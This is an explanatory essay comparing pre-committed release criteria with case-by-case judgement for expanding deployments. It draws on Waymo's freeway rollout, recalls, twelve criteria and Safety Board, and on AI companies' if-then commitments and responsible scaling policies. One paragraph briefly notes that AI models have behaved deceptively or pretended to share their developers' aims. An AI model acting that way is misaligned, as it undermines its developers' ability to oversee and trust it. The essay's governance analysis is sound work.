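# Fixed criteria or case-by-case judgement for expanding an AI deployment

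## What an expansion gate decides and what can be fixed in advance

Developers of driverless cars and large AI models usually release a system in stages. They start with a few users, one city or a limited set of functions, watch what happens, and then widen the deployment. An expansion gate is the decision point before each widening, where someone reviews the evidence and decides whether to proceed (a go) or hold back (a no-go). People who design gates disagree about how much of that decision to settle in advance. A developer can pre-commit, which means writing down before the evidence is in what the system must achieve and what happens if it falls short, in a way that makes it hard to change its mind later. Or it can leave the decision to the discretion of the people at the gate, who weigh whatever seems relevant at the time.

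Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, took its cars onto freeways in steps of this kind. It planned for its own employees to be the first to ride Phoenix freeways without a human driver, according to its *From surface streets to freeways, safely expanding our rider-only testing* (2024). Public riders followed in November 2025. To justify that step, Waymo's *Taking riders further safely with freeways* (2025) cites millions of freeway miles with employees and guests in three cities, further testing, and talks with safety officials.

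One reason to expand in steps is that serious crashes are so rare that a small fleet cannot drive enough miles to measure how often they happen. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023), which describes Waymo's method, states that statistical confidence improves as the deployment grows, and that high confidence in after-the-fact measures such as crash counts will take years. Each decision to expand therefore rests on a prediction, and the expansion itself produces much of the data that could confirm or refute it. The other reason is that a fault in twenty cars can hurt fewer people than the same fault in two thousand.

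Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) lists software updates that affect safety and new vehicle platforms, as well as new territory, as occasions for a gate. For a developer of AI models, the occasion is often a stronger model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company defines levels of dangerous capability and tests models for them before deployment. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes approval at Waymo as a decision about both whether a release goes out and how. The company can exclude a difficult condition such as denser fog, slow the rollout, cap the fleet's mileage, or drive fewer of the miles in a city it understands less well.

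A vehicle's operational design domain is the set of conditions (roads, weather, speeds, places) in which its developer designs it to operate. Adding freeways or territory enlarges that domain. On 21 November 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) added part of Northern California to Waymo's domain, as a map on file with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) shows.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after safety measures are in place. Nobody can bring it to zero, so industry standards define safety as the absence of *unreasonable* risk. Favarò and colleagues take their definition of unreasonable from ISO 26262, an international standard for vehicle safety, under which a risk is unreasonable if society's moral concepts make it unacceptable in a given context. Applying that definition requires judgement, whatever numbers a company later attaches to it. A developer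 defends its judgement in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

### The parts of a gate

A gate has six parts: a measure, a threshold, the evidence required, a rule that turns evidence into a decision, a person or body that decides, and a procedure for waiving or amending any of these. A developer can fix some of these parts in advance and leave the rest open, so the question "are the criteria fixed?" often has no simple yes-or-no answer.

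The measure usually stands in for something that nobody can observe directly. For a car, the measure might be predicted collisions per million miles. With AI models, the gap between what is measured and what matters can be very wide. Holden Karnofsky's 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment gives the example of a model that could talk a novice through building a chemical or biological weapon. The ideal experiment would give some novices the model and a control group only search engines and textbooks, then compare how many in each group succeed. Nobody can run that experiment, so developers mostly ask the model chemistry and biology questions that are easier than the real task. A model that does badly on them is probably far from the dangerous capability, but one that does well may or may not have it.

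The threshold is the value of the measure at which the decision changes. If the measure is a rough proxy, a developer can set the threshold with a buffer, so that safeguards start when the capability looks near, before it is clearly present.

Requirements for evidence differ from thresholds for performance, though the two are easily confused. Fredly (2026), in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, reports that makers of light vehicles must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and 50,000 without one before they can apply to deploy. This rule sets a minimum amount of testing without setting how well the cars must drive, and 50,000 miles is far too few to reveal a rate of serious crashes. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), a proposal for a machine-readable licensing standard, explicitly separates the two. Before the system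 computes any score, it checks that every required kind of evidence is present and valid. If something is missing, the policy either denies the deployment or sends it to a human reviewer. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists more varied evidence, including model evaluations, outside research, expert consultation and experience with models already released.

Somebody then has to combine the results. Suppose a system meets eleven criteria and misses one. If each criterion is a floor, a minimum the system must meet, the expansion stops. If the developer adds up scores, the expansion may go ahead. If a board weighs all the results together, as Waymo's does with its twelve criteria, the outcome depends on the board's judgement. A developer can also fix a threshold without fixing what happens when a system crosses it. Karnofsky noted that Google DeepMind's framework, as it stood in 2024,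 named the relevant capability levels but left the company to choose safeguards case by case, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic had tied particular safeguards to particular levels.

More than one body may decide. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes how the manufacturer uses its safety case to decide whether the system is ready for official assessment, and the approval authority then uses the same case to decide whether the system may go on the road.

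Finally, a criterion can be waived or amended. A waiver is a recorded decision to proceed although the criterion is not met, whereas an amendment changes the criterion for later decisions too. The same paper describes an arrangement in which a waiver can lead to something like an amendment. Authorities issue "acceptable means of compliance", recognised but non-binding ways to meet a regulation. A manufacturer may propose a different way, and if the authority accepts it, the authority may add it to the recognised list.

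### When it is set, who sees it, who can change it

People arguing about fixed criteria tend to treat three separate questions as one: when somebody sets the criterion, who can see it, and who can change it. Publishing a criterion does not make it precise, and a company can bind its engineers to an exact number without disclosing it to outsiders.

Waymo provides an example of each. Its teams set or reconfirm thresholds, which the company calls targets, before each evaluation cycle, but Favarò and colleagues omit the values from their 2025 paper and refer readers to other publications for how the company sets some of them. In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company said it would enter new environments and "proceed when these methodologies support a determination of readiness". That statement is public, but nobody could use it to show that a particular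 decision to proceed was a mistake.

| Criterion | Precise before the evidence is in? | Public? | Who can change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's 50,000 test miles per phase | Yes | Yes | The DMV, by amending its regulations |
| Waymo's targets for a release | Yes, for those with numbers | Mostly not | Waymo's Safety Board |
| Waymo's 2020 statement on readiness | No | Yes | Waymo |
| An invented committee that votes without stated grounds | No | No | The committee |

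The last column is important. At Waymo, the Safety Board approves the targets and later approves the release that the company has measured against them. A target that the board set in March would still constrain it in June, but how tightly depends on how hard it would be for the board to revise the target in May.

### An operator that wants to add freeways

A hypothetical operator has 100 robotaxis on the streets of one city and wants to add freeways. Each car has been driving 200 freeway miles a day with only employees aboard, which makes 20,000 miles a day for the fleet and 4 million in 200 days. In this example, human drivers on the same freeways have one injury crash per million miles. All the numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

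Written as a fixed numerical test, the gate might read:

> The company will start carrying passengers on freeways if its cars have had no more than two injury crashes in 4 million freeway miles with employees aboard. If they have had three or more, it will not. The safety board checks the count and may not waive or change the test before the decision.

Written as a judgement, it might read:

> The company will open freeways to passengers when its safety board has reviewed the evidence it considers relevant and finds the residual risk reasonable.

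By the end of the 200 days, there has been one injury crash, in which another driver ran into the back of a robotaxi. A robotaxi has also driven past closure signs into a lane reserved for road works eight times. Each time the lane was empty and nobody was hurt.

Under the fixed test the company opens freeways, because one crash is fewer than three. A board that has to find the risk reasonable could well refuse, because some night there will be a crew in the lane, and eight entries of the same kind look more like a fault than bad luck. The board could also approve if it believed that a software update had cured the fault, since the wording allows either decision. The fixed test can also be the stricter one. If the fleet had no lane entries but three injury crashes, all caused by speeding drivers who hit a robotaxi from behind, the fixed test would block an expansion that many boards would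 have approved.

Waymo faced a situation similar to the lane-closure case in 2026. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, lists six times its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix in April, and seven times they entered freeway lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. An internal committee restricted freeway driving after each set of incidents, and in June Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall. Waymo began restoring freeway routes for passengers on 29 July, starting in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

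In November the California DMV barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the department acted after three Waymos entered a construction closure on Highway 101 and after a separate incident involving highway patrol vehicles. Waymo replied that the events on Highway 101 had involved no injuries or collisions. Both accounts can be accurate, since the department was responding to a recurring pattern rather than to a number of crashes.

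Using a rate instead of a count would not have ended the argument. Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* gives the company's figure of more than 10,000 passages through construction zones a day, and thirteen wrong entries are very few by comparison. But that figure does not separate freeways from city streets, where cars move more slowly. As Paoletto reports it, the condition for lifting the ban includes no number. Waymo must prove that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions.

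### Two ways to be wrong

A false go is a decision to expand when the system is not safe enough, and a false no-go is a decision to hold back a system that is safe enough. Both versions of the invented gate can produce either error, but the operator can calculate in advance how often chance will produce them only if the gate uses the fixed test.

If crashes occur independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. Suppose also that the operator requires a car to be safer than human drivers. A car that only matches them would average four injury crashes in 4 million miles. The chance that it has two or fewer, and so passes by luck, is e⁻⁴ × (1 + 4 + 8), or about 24 per cent. A car four times as safe would average one crash, but it would still have three or more, and fail, about 8 per cent of the time.

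| Fixed test | Car no safer than a human driver passes (false go) | Car four times as safe fails (false no-go) |
|---|---|---|
| At most 2 injury crashes in 4 million miles | 24% | 8% |
| At most 1 in 4 million miles | 9% | 26% |
| At most 4 in 8 million miles | 10% | 5% |

With the same miles, a stricter threshold produces fewer false goes but more false no-goes. Doubling the miles reduces both, but passengers cannot use the service for another 200 days. The board's judgement might have better or worse error rates than these, but nobody can calculate them from the wording.

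The two errors also harm different people. A false go endangers passengers, as well as other drivers and road crews who, unlike the passengers, did not choose to take part. The operator also faces recalls, lawsuits and lost permits. With a false no-go, the operator loses revenue and its customers lose a quicker trip. If the robotaxi would have been safer than a human driver, some people are also injured who otherwise would not have been. In the invented example, the fleet would drive 7.3 million freeway miles a year. If every one of those miles replaced a human-driven one, a car four times as safe would prevent five or six injury crashes a year. Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025) claims a much larger advantage, a more than tenfold reduction in crashes with serious injury or worse. But the company had opened freeways to the public only that November, so the figure is weak evidence about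 freeway safety.

After a false go for robotaxis, investigators can often identify the victims and trace the crash to the decision to expand. Someone hurt by a false no-go is in an ordinary crash with a human driver, and the police report does not connect that crash to a robotaxi that stayed off the road. With an AI model, a false go may injure people who never used it, such as victims of a weapon it helped someone build. A false no-go deprives users of a tool that was safe enough to release and may leave the developer paying for safeguards against a danger the model did not pose.

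## The case for fixing criteria in advance

If a developer does not decide in advance how safe is safe enough, it has to decide when the expansion comes up for approval, and by then it usually wants to go ahead. The operator that hopes to add freeways, for example, may have leased a depot near the airport, hired people to run it and told investors which month the service will start before its safety board meets. The board then has to decide whether the residual risk is "reasonable", without the people a wrong answer would injure being present. Its members can reach a yes without lying, by asking for a second analysis of every crash that counts against the launch and accepting the first analysis of everything in its favour.

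Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives it as a reason for AI companies to decide early what level of risk they will accept, so that they cannot later adjust the level to fit the system they have just built. A company that wants to limit how much its model adds to the danger of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure must first estimate how large that danger already is, but it has to set the limit before anyone estimates the model's contribution.

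An early promise is also easier to obtain. A company gives up very little by promising to stop if its next system fails when it does not yet know whether the system will pass. After a failure, stopping would mean giving up a launch, so the company would be less willing to make the promise and would be tempted to break one it had already made. Economists have modelled this temptation for central banks.

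### A target for engineers and a check for outsiders

Engineers can work towards a criterion only if they know what it is. Karnofsky points out in his primer for the Carnegie Endowment that with a written commitment, the people who design evaluations know what they are trying to detect, and the company can plan backwards from it. If the company expects a dangerous capability in three years, it can work out how many security staff it must hire by then. He quotes Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as saying that several of its teams "had to greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of being ready. That is the company's own account, and some of the hiring might have happened anyway.

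Nuclear power offers an older and more exact example of criteria fixed in advance. The US regulator requires reactor designs to have a calculated frequency of core damage of no more than once in 10,000 years, according to *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong*, an essay that criticises AI companies for lacking numerical limits. By the essay's figures, utilities ask for one in 100,000, and the best operating plants achieve about one in a million. The limit gave designers a clear target and let critics check whether they had met it, though the figures do not prove that it caused the improvement.

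The essay argues for thresholds mainly with those critics in mind. A threshold makes a commitment falsifiable and prevents "goalpost moving", which matters most when a company's activity puts other people at risk. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who works on driverless car safety, gives that industry similar advice. His list of ways to build trust includes "stating release criteria in advance & tracking metrics" (Koopman, 2024). For AI models, Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) argues that concrete public policies let outsiders debate whether a company's precautions are adequate. He adds that "a vague promise to improve safety at some unspecified future time isn't enough".

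People who favour fixing criteria in advance still disagree about which criteria to fix. Most AI companies that set thresholds set them for capabilities, such as the ability to help a novice build a weapon. The risk-management essay argues that a capability is only an indicator of risk, and calls for limits on the harm itself, such as a maximum 0.1 per cent chance of killing more than 1 per cent of humanity. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* adds that a company with separate capability thresholds for, say, biology and hacking may unknowingly tolerate much more risk in one field than in the other.

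A limit on risk is the better criterion if somebody can estimate the risk. The essay itself concedes that engineers can rule out accidents at a nuclear plant far more confidently than anyone can for a large AI model, because they understand the plant. If the estimate could be wrong by a factor of a hundred, a company that wants to go ahead can leave the limit alone and dispute the estimate. Outsiders also cannot easily compare companies yet. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved how developers could apply criteria for acceptable risk consistently enough to allow such comparisons.

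### Choosing the test after seeing the results

Suppose an unsafe system has a 5 per cent chance of passing any one test by luck. If the developer names one test beforehand, the chance of wrongly expanding the deployment is 5 per cent. If the developer runs five independent tests and may then cite any one that the system passed, the chance rises to 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent, because the system is held back only if it fails all five. With ten tests the chance is 40 per cent, and with twenty it is 64 per cent.

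Tests of the same system are rarely independent. Hard braking, near misses and crashes all come from the same cars on the same roads. If all five measures rose and fell together, the chance would stay at 5 per cent, as with a single test. The chance cannot exceed 25 per cent (five times 5) however the tests are related, so 23 per cent is close to the worst case for five tests.

But a developer usually has many more than five options, because every measure involves decisions about which data to count. In *Flexibility in reaction time analysis*, Morís Fernández and Vadillo (2020) simulated a routine task in psychology, cleaning up measurements of how fast people respond. When they combined several common cleaning methods, the rate of false positives rose to 17 per cent, in a field where researchers usually aim for 5. A robotaxi company can similarly leave out crashes that another driver caused,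 drop the miles driven in heavy rain, or compare its cars with a different group of human drivers. Each choice may be defensible, but a company that makes them after seeing the crash count can tell which ones help its case.

A developer can also choose when to stop counting. *A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N* uses simulations to show how researchers produce false findings by testing, adding participants and testing again. The invented freeway operator could do much the same. Its fixed test has a 24 per cent chance of passing a car that is no safer than a human driver. Suppose that after each failure the company updates the software, declares the old miles irrelevant and starts a new count. If the updates don't affect the car's safety, it has a 56 per cent chance of passing within three attempts.

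Restarting the count after an update may be justified if the update corrected a real fault. A fixed criterion therefore has to specify what kind of change restarts the count and how many attempts the company gets.

A developer that fixes its criteria in advance can still use several tests. If it announces beforehand that passing any one of five tests is enough, it can make each test harder, so that an unsafe system passes it only 1 per cent of the time. The overall chance of approving an unsafe system then falls back to about 5 per cent. Nobody can make this correction afterwards without knowing how many tests the developer would have been willing to use.

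This arithmetic applies when a developer needs only one pass. If a board has to look at all five results and sees four failures, the arithmetic no longer holds, unless the board may also decide at that point which failures matter.

Medical research offers a real comparison. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. They looked at each trial's primary outcome, the measure that decides whether the treatment worked. Around 2000, the trials' investigators began to register that outcome publicly in advance on ClinicalTrials.gov.

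| Published | Trials | Registered before publication | Significant benefit on the primary outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2000 | 30 | None | 17 (57%) |
| 2000 or later | 25 | All | 2 (8%) |

Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If their investigators had been free to choose the outcome at the end, nearly half could have reported success, not far below the earlier rate.

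Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the fall. Every unregistered trial came before 2000 and every registered one after, so the data can't separate the effect of registration from that of other changes around then. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, so a new treatment had less to add. The institute was also directly involved in nearly 80 per cent of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. They could discount a few rival explanations. For example, a switch to tougher comparisons is unlikely, because about 60 per cent of trials used a placebo in both periods.

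The 8 per cent may also be unusually low by chance, because there were only 25 later trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* (2024) reports that 33 of 120 very large trials, or 28 per cent, significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. Investigators in those twelve trials had a success that they could not present as the main result, so registration probably accounts for part of the drop, but the comparison cannot show how much.

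### If-then commitments

The best-known form of pre-commitment for AI models is the if-then commitment. Karnofsky writes, "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." If the mitigations are not ready, the developer delays deployment or development until they are.

He works out the details for the novice weapon-builder, who has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. He calls the capability that triggers the commitment a tripwire. A model crosses it if the model's advice would give that person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10 per cent. The developer may then deploy the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain it. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should neither deploy the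 model nor keep a copy.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described the same idea a year earlier, when it was called ARC Evals. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) asks a developer to write down which capabilities would make it unsafe to continue and which protections it relies on. The developer should also state how it will test for those capabilities, whether it is prepared to pause if they appear before the protections are ready, and how outsiders can verify that it keeps these commitments.

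Part of the appeal was political, because people could support such a policy whether they expected dangerous models next year, in fifty years or never. The policy would force precautions once those models arrived, but require little more than testing until then.

Anthropic adopted the first policy of this kind in September 2023. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes a commitment to pause scaling or delay new models whenever their development outran the company's safety procedures. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published policies in March 2025. Nine of the policies included capability thresholds, and eight included conditions for halting a deployment. Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes.

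The idea included an escape clause from the start. METR worried that cautious developers would stop while careless ones rushed ahead. It therefore suggested that a developer might continue if it judged the risk from others' work unacceptably high and had exhausted every other remedy, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its own work was no longer safe.

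The risk-management essay calls this the "white knight clause" and argues that it defeats the commitment, because no company regards itself as the bad guy. That objection is hard to answer, because the company would be judging whether the condition holds when it most wants to continue, which is the situation pre-commitment was supposed to avoid. METR's wording does at least discourage companies from using the clause, since few would enjoy announcing that their own models are dangerous.

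Some people who want AI companies to pause have proposed retroactive if-then commitments, under which companies would act now on the commitments they would have made several years ago. In 2020, the argument goes, a sensible commitment might have been to pause if a model behaved deceptively or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done such things or come close. On this view, companies should pause at least until safety researchers agree on what mitigations are needed and the companies have put them in place.

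The proposal is a useful way to notice that standards have slipped. A company that now accepts behaviour it would have found alarming in 2020 ought to be able to explain what it has learned since. But the proposal is flawed as a rule for deciding, because nobody made the promise in 2020. Whoever drafts it today is choosing the test after seeing the results, and can get a no-go by picking an "if" that the models have already met.

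### When the early criterion is wrong

Supporters of if-then commitments mostly accept the objection that people who write a criterion early know less than they will later. Karnofsky expects that many current evaluations and mitigations "could look ill-conceived after just another year or two". Christiano praised Anthropic for naming specific test results that would trigger stronger safeguards, and in the same post called the tests "extremely rough and preliminary".

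Others think that asking for precision too soon does harm. One reader who replied to *RSPs are pauses done right*, an essay in favour of responsible scaling policies, called it "potentially quite dangerous" to expect concrete detail on the criteria for ending a pause in AI development "before we're ready to give it". The reader also worried about growing pressure on the field to produce things it can measure.

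Supporters reply that a company can still correct a bad criterion, as long as it cannot do so quietly in the week of the launch. METR asked for policies that nobody could change in a "rushed or opaque way". Anthropic's 2023 policy required the company to publish any change and get the board's approval. Christiano thought this would make any change deliberate and was "much better than nothing", though he would have preferred independent oversight. By March 2025, all twelve companies in METR's count had a process for updating their policies, including three whose policies contained no capability thresholds.

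Some commitments are also less likely to go out of date. Strong security for a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, protects against many kinds of misuse, including some that nobody has thought of. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* similarly argues for fixing the acceptable level of risk and leaving the safety measures open, so that a company can replace a measure that proves useless without changing the limit.

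Slow amendment makes it harder for a company to loosen a criterion, but it also delays tightening one that is too lax. The invented operator's test, for instance, took no account of robotaxis entering closed lanes. If the company needed ninety days' notice to add lane entries to the test, it would be carrying passengers on the freeway before the change took effect. The operator could avoid this by allowing itself to tighten the test at once and loosen it only slowly, but somebody would still have to notice the lane entries and decide that they mattered. Karnofsky himself doubts that if-then commitments suit risks that build up through many small incidents, and suggests that it may be better to watch for trouble and react to it.

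## The case for judgement at each step, and how Waymo decides

People who prefer to leave the decision to judgement start from cases like the invented freeway operator's. Its board would know about the eight lane entries by the time it met, and it would be strange for the members to ignore them just because nobody had thought of road works when writing the test. A board that decides later knows more, and a criterion written early prevents it from using some of what it has learned.

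The operator could add closed lanes to its test, but it would still have to think of everything else that might go wrong, and real incidents are often peculiar. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) mentions a collision in which a Waymo followed an officer's directions at an intersection and the officer was then briefly obstructed. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that in November 2026 another Waymo drove onto the shoulder of a freeway to try to overtake police who were deliberately slowing all the traffic. According to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), the cars keep meeting situations they have no script to handle as the company spreads to more cities. The people who write tests for the cars haven't anticipated these situations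 either.

A catch-all clause such as "and nothing else has happened that suggests the cars are unsafe" might help, but somebody would have to judge what counts. Developers of AI models have the same difficulty with capabilities that nobody predicted. By 2026 Karnofsky, who had set out the if-then commitment two years earlier, was arguing for more flexibility.

Surprises of this kind are a much stronger reason to let a board refuse a system that has passed its test than to let it approve one that has failed. Justifying approval would take evidence that fixed tests often reject systems that are safe enough.

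### When a system must pass every test

Suppose a gate has twelve criteria, as Waymo's does, and a system must meet all of them. A safe system might have a 5 per cent chance of missing each one through bad luck. If the twelve results are independent, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46 per cent, so the operator would hold back a safe system nearly half the time. The figure would be lower if the results were correlated, as it was for the developer that could cite any test it liked.

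The operator can loosen the floors until a safe system misses each one only 0.4 per cent of the time, which brings its chance of missing at least one back to about 5 per cent. But looser floors are also easier for unsafe systems to clear. A board that can investigate a single miss avoids this trade-off if it is good at telling bad luck from a fault.

The operator could instead combine all the results into one score, so that a strong result makes up for a weak one, but nobody knows how to calculate that score. Waymo's criteria cover, among other things, collisions per million miles, time spent blocking other traffic, how hard the cars would be to hack, and how many of the planned safety analyses engineers have finished. Combining these would require deciding how many stalled cars are as bad as one hacked car. The same event can also count twice, because Waymo's assessment of how its cars behave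 around pedestrians and cyclists draws on the results for all the other criteria. In their 2025 paper on approving deployments, Favarò and colleagues accept that a fully quantitative total of the risks is "not currently achievable".

They also reject what they call a "false choice" between average results and conduct in single events. A fleet can have an excellent injury rate while its cars do something a competent driver would not, such as driving at speed past cones into a closed lane. Waymo wants to look at both, which seems right. But there is no formula for deciding what to do when a fleet has good average results but bad individual events, as the company's freeway service did in 2026.

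### Goodhart's law

Another weakness of both floors and scores is that people start working to improve the number. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical relationships tend to break down when officials use them to steer the economy.

The freeway operator can run into this without any dishonesty. Suppose its cars are no safer than human drivers, averaging one injury crash per million miles, with a rate of 1.6 in busy hours and 0.4 in quiet hours. If the cars drive half their miles in each, they have a 24 per cent chance of passing the fixed test of no more than two crashes in 4 million miles. Now the company announces the test, and the engineers who have to reach 4 million miles schedule the cars for quiet hours, when they can cover more ground. The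 expected number of crashes falls from 4 to 1.6 and the chance of passing rises to 78 per cent, although the cars are no safer than before.

A better test would specify the mix of hours, but engineers under pressure might then favour easier lanes or drier weeks, and the company would have to amend the test again. A board with discretion can ask when and where the cars drove, and discount the result if it judges the conditions too easy.

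But discretion does not solve the problem. Engineers can learn which charts persuade a board as easily as they can learn a threshold, and a board that approves whatever looks good on its usual charts has, in effect, set a target. Waymo's board sees a set of frequently updated measures called the "hillclimbing report", which shows whether each software update improves performance. Favarò and colleagues treat the report as supplementary information and say they do not intend the software to formally optimise these measures.

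A fault in Waymo's software shows how pursuing one sensible aim can defeat another. The cars have features that keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After a software release in August 2025, a car that had stopped for a school bus would sometimes wrongly register that it was in the bus's way and drive on while the stop arm was still out, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Nothing in the filing suggests that engineers were trying to meet a target for keeping out of the way. Still, "impeded progress" is one of Waymo's twelve criteria, and a gate that gave it heavy weight would have encouraged faults of this kind.

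### Waymo's twelve criteria

Waymo has published three accounts of how it decides. In 2020 it described its methods, such as hazard analysis, simulation and driving on public roads, and said it combined their results with engineering judgement. The 2023 paper set out the safety case and divided the risks into three layers: the vehicle with its sensors and computers, its driving behaviour, and operations such as remote assistance and maintenance. Neither paper explained how the company uses the results to decide whether to go ahead. The 2025 paper comes closer to explaining this by listing criteria and describing who decides.

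Some of the twelve criteria concern engineering work more than driving. For system safety, engineers list hazards, estimate how likely each one is and how bad its worst plausible outcome would be, and reduce any risk that exceeds a target. For cybersecurity, they weigh how easily an attack could succeed against how much harm it could do. For verification and validation, they must attach explicit, measurable checks to every requirement. If a requirement fails its checks, engineers assess the remaining risk instead of automatically stopping the release, and any risk above "very low" goes into a separate risk management process.

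Six criteria concern how the car drives. Besides collision avoidance testing and predicted collision risk, they are:

- impeded progress, which covers improper stops, slow driving and cars that staff have to retrieve;
- compliance with the rules of the road;
- behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists;
- performance in situations that could cause severe injuries, including how often engineers are still discovering new ones.

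The remaining three deal with known problems. One requires engineers to trace the cause of every relevant software bug and decide what to do about it, assuming the worst plausible severity. Another tracks open risks and whether staff resolve them on time. The last, field safety, covers monitoring cars in service and includes the power to suspend all or part of the service.

Predicted collision risk is the closest of the twelve to the invented operator's test. Waymo predicts how many collisions per million miles the new release will have at each level of severity, and compares this with a human rate adjusted for similar driving. The prediction combines real collisions and near misses with others that engineers simulate by working out how recorded events could have gone differently.

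Near misses are far more common than crashes, so including them gives a steadier estimate from fewer miles. It also makes the estimate depend on the simulator. Suppose a fleet has 200 near misses in 4 million miles. If the simulator implies that one in 200 would normally end in an injury, the prediction is one injury crash, and the car looks four times as safe as the human drivers in the invented example. If it implies one in 50, the prediction is four, and the car looks no safer than they are. Perhaps for this reason, Waymo's reviewers consider not only the predicted rate but also how confident they are in the gap between the car and human drivers, whether the new release has become worse than earlier ones, and how the car behaves in particular kinds of encounter.

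Collision avoidance testing measures how well the car responds when someone else creates the danger, for instance by pulling out in front of it. Waymo runs the car through simulated and staged conflicts and compares its responses with those of a reference driver. One reference is NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), a model of a sober driver who is already looking at the danger. This is a demanding comparison because many human drivers in real crashes are looking elsewhere.

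In each scenario, Waymo rates the car as better than, even with or worse than the reference driver, depending on whether a collision happens and how badly it would injure someone. It then grades the scenarios in groups, such as conflicts with other vehicles or with pedestrians, and each group has its own minimum passing score. Suppose a group has 100 scenarios, and the car does better in 15, worse in 5 and equally well in the rest. If the score were the difference, the car would get plus 10. It could pass even if the five bad results all involved children running out from behind parked vans. That pattern would show up only if somebody put those five in their own group or looked at them separately.

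### From the methodology owners to the Safety Board

Each criterion has a methodology owner, a specialist responsible for its method. Before an evaluation starts, the owners recommend targets. A Steering Committee of senior technical and managerial staff reviews these targets and turns them into formal guidance for the release. The Safety Board then approves the guidance, with changes if it sees fit.

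After the results come in, each owner writes a report on the release and presents it to the others. The committee considers the reports together and drafts a recommendation, and the board decides. Newer methods usually start as background information for the board and become formal criteria only after what the paper calls a "graduation process". Separate reviews check whether Waymo's staff are ready to support the release and respond to incidents, for example when Waymo adds freeways.

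Engineering, product, operations, safety and legal staff all take part. A separate team writes the safety case, partly to reduce confirmation bias, and another internal reviewer checks its work. Waymo has also commissioned an outside audit. But everyone in all three tiers works for Waymo, and some of the managers among them presumably also care about the launch date.

When the board approves an expansion, it also sets the conditions in scope, the pace of the rollout, the mileage cap and the split of miles between cities. For example, two cities may both get rain within the approved range, but the board can allow fewer miles in the one whose weather is harder to predict. The mileage cap limits the damage from a wrong prediction. If the true injury-crash rate could be anywhere from 0.25 to 1 per million miles, a cap of 2 million miles keeps the expected number of injury crashes to two at most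 while the company learns the actual rate.

One of the better arguments for judgement is that it allows partial approval. Under its fixed test, the invented operator could only open freeways or keep them closed. Using judgement, its board might have opened them to ten cars, or only at hours when no road crews were working. A company could write graded outcomes into a fixed test, with a different mileage cap for each crash count, but it would have to know in advance which conditions would need restricting.

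### What Waymo fixes and what it judges

| Part of the decision | Does Waymo settle it before the evaluation? | What Favarò and colleagues disclose |
|---|---|---|
| The twelve criteria | Yes, though it may revise them | A description of each |
| The targets | Yes, it sets or reconfirms them before each cycle | No values |
| The relative weight of the criteria | No formal ranking | Some may weigh more than others |
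| The consequence of missing a target | No general rule | A single failing indicator seldom decides |
| The way the results combine | No formula | A "qualitative aggregation" |
| The terms of an approval | No, the board sets them when it approves | The kinds of terms, without figures |

Waymo has thus committed in advance to what it will measure and, at least internally, to the results it hopes to see, but not to what it will do if the results are different. In one place, the paper prints a threshold as ">X%" instead of giving the number.

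Favarò and colleagues write that no criterion dominates the others, and that a finding of unreasonable risk seldom comes from one failing indicator. They add in a footnote that a single event can still block an entire deployment or restrict one already under way, and that both have happened. The two statements are compatible if the board treats some events as too serious for good results elsewhere to make up for them. In that case, Waymo has something like minimum requirements in practice, but nobody outside the company can tell what they are or whether they would be the same next time.

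### Expansion and recalls, 2025 and 2026

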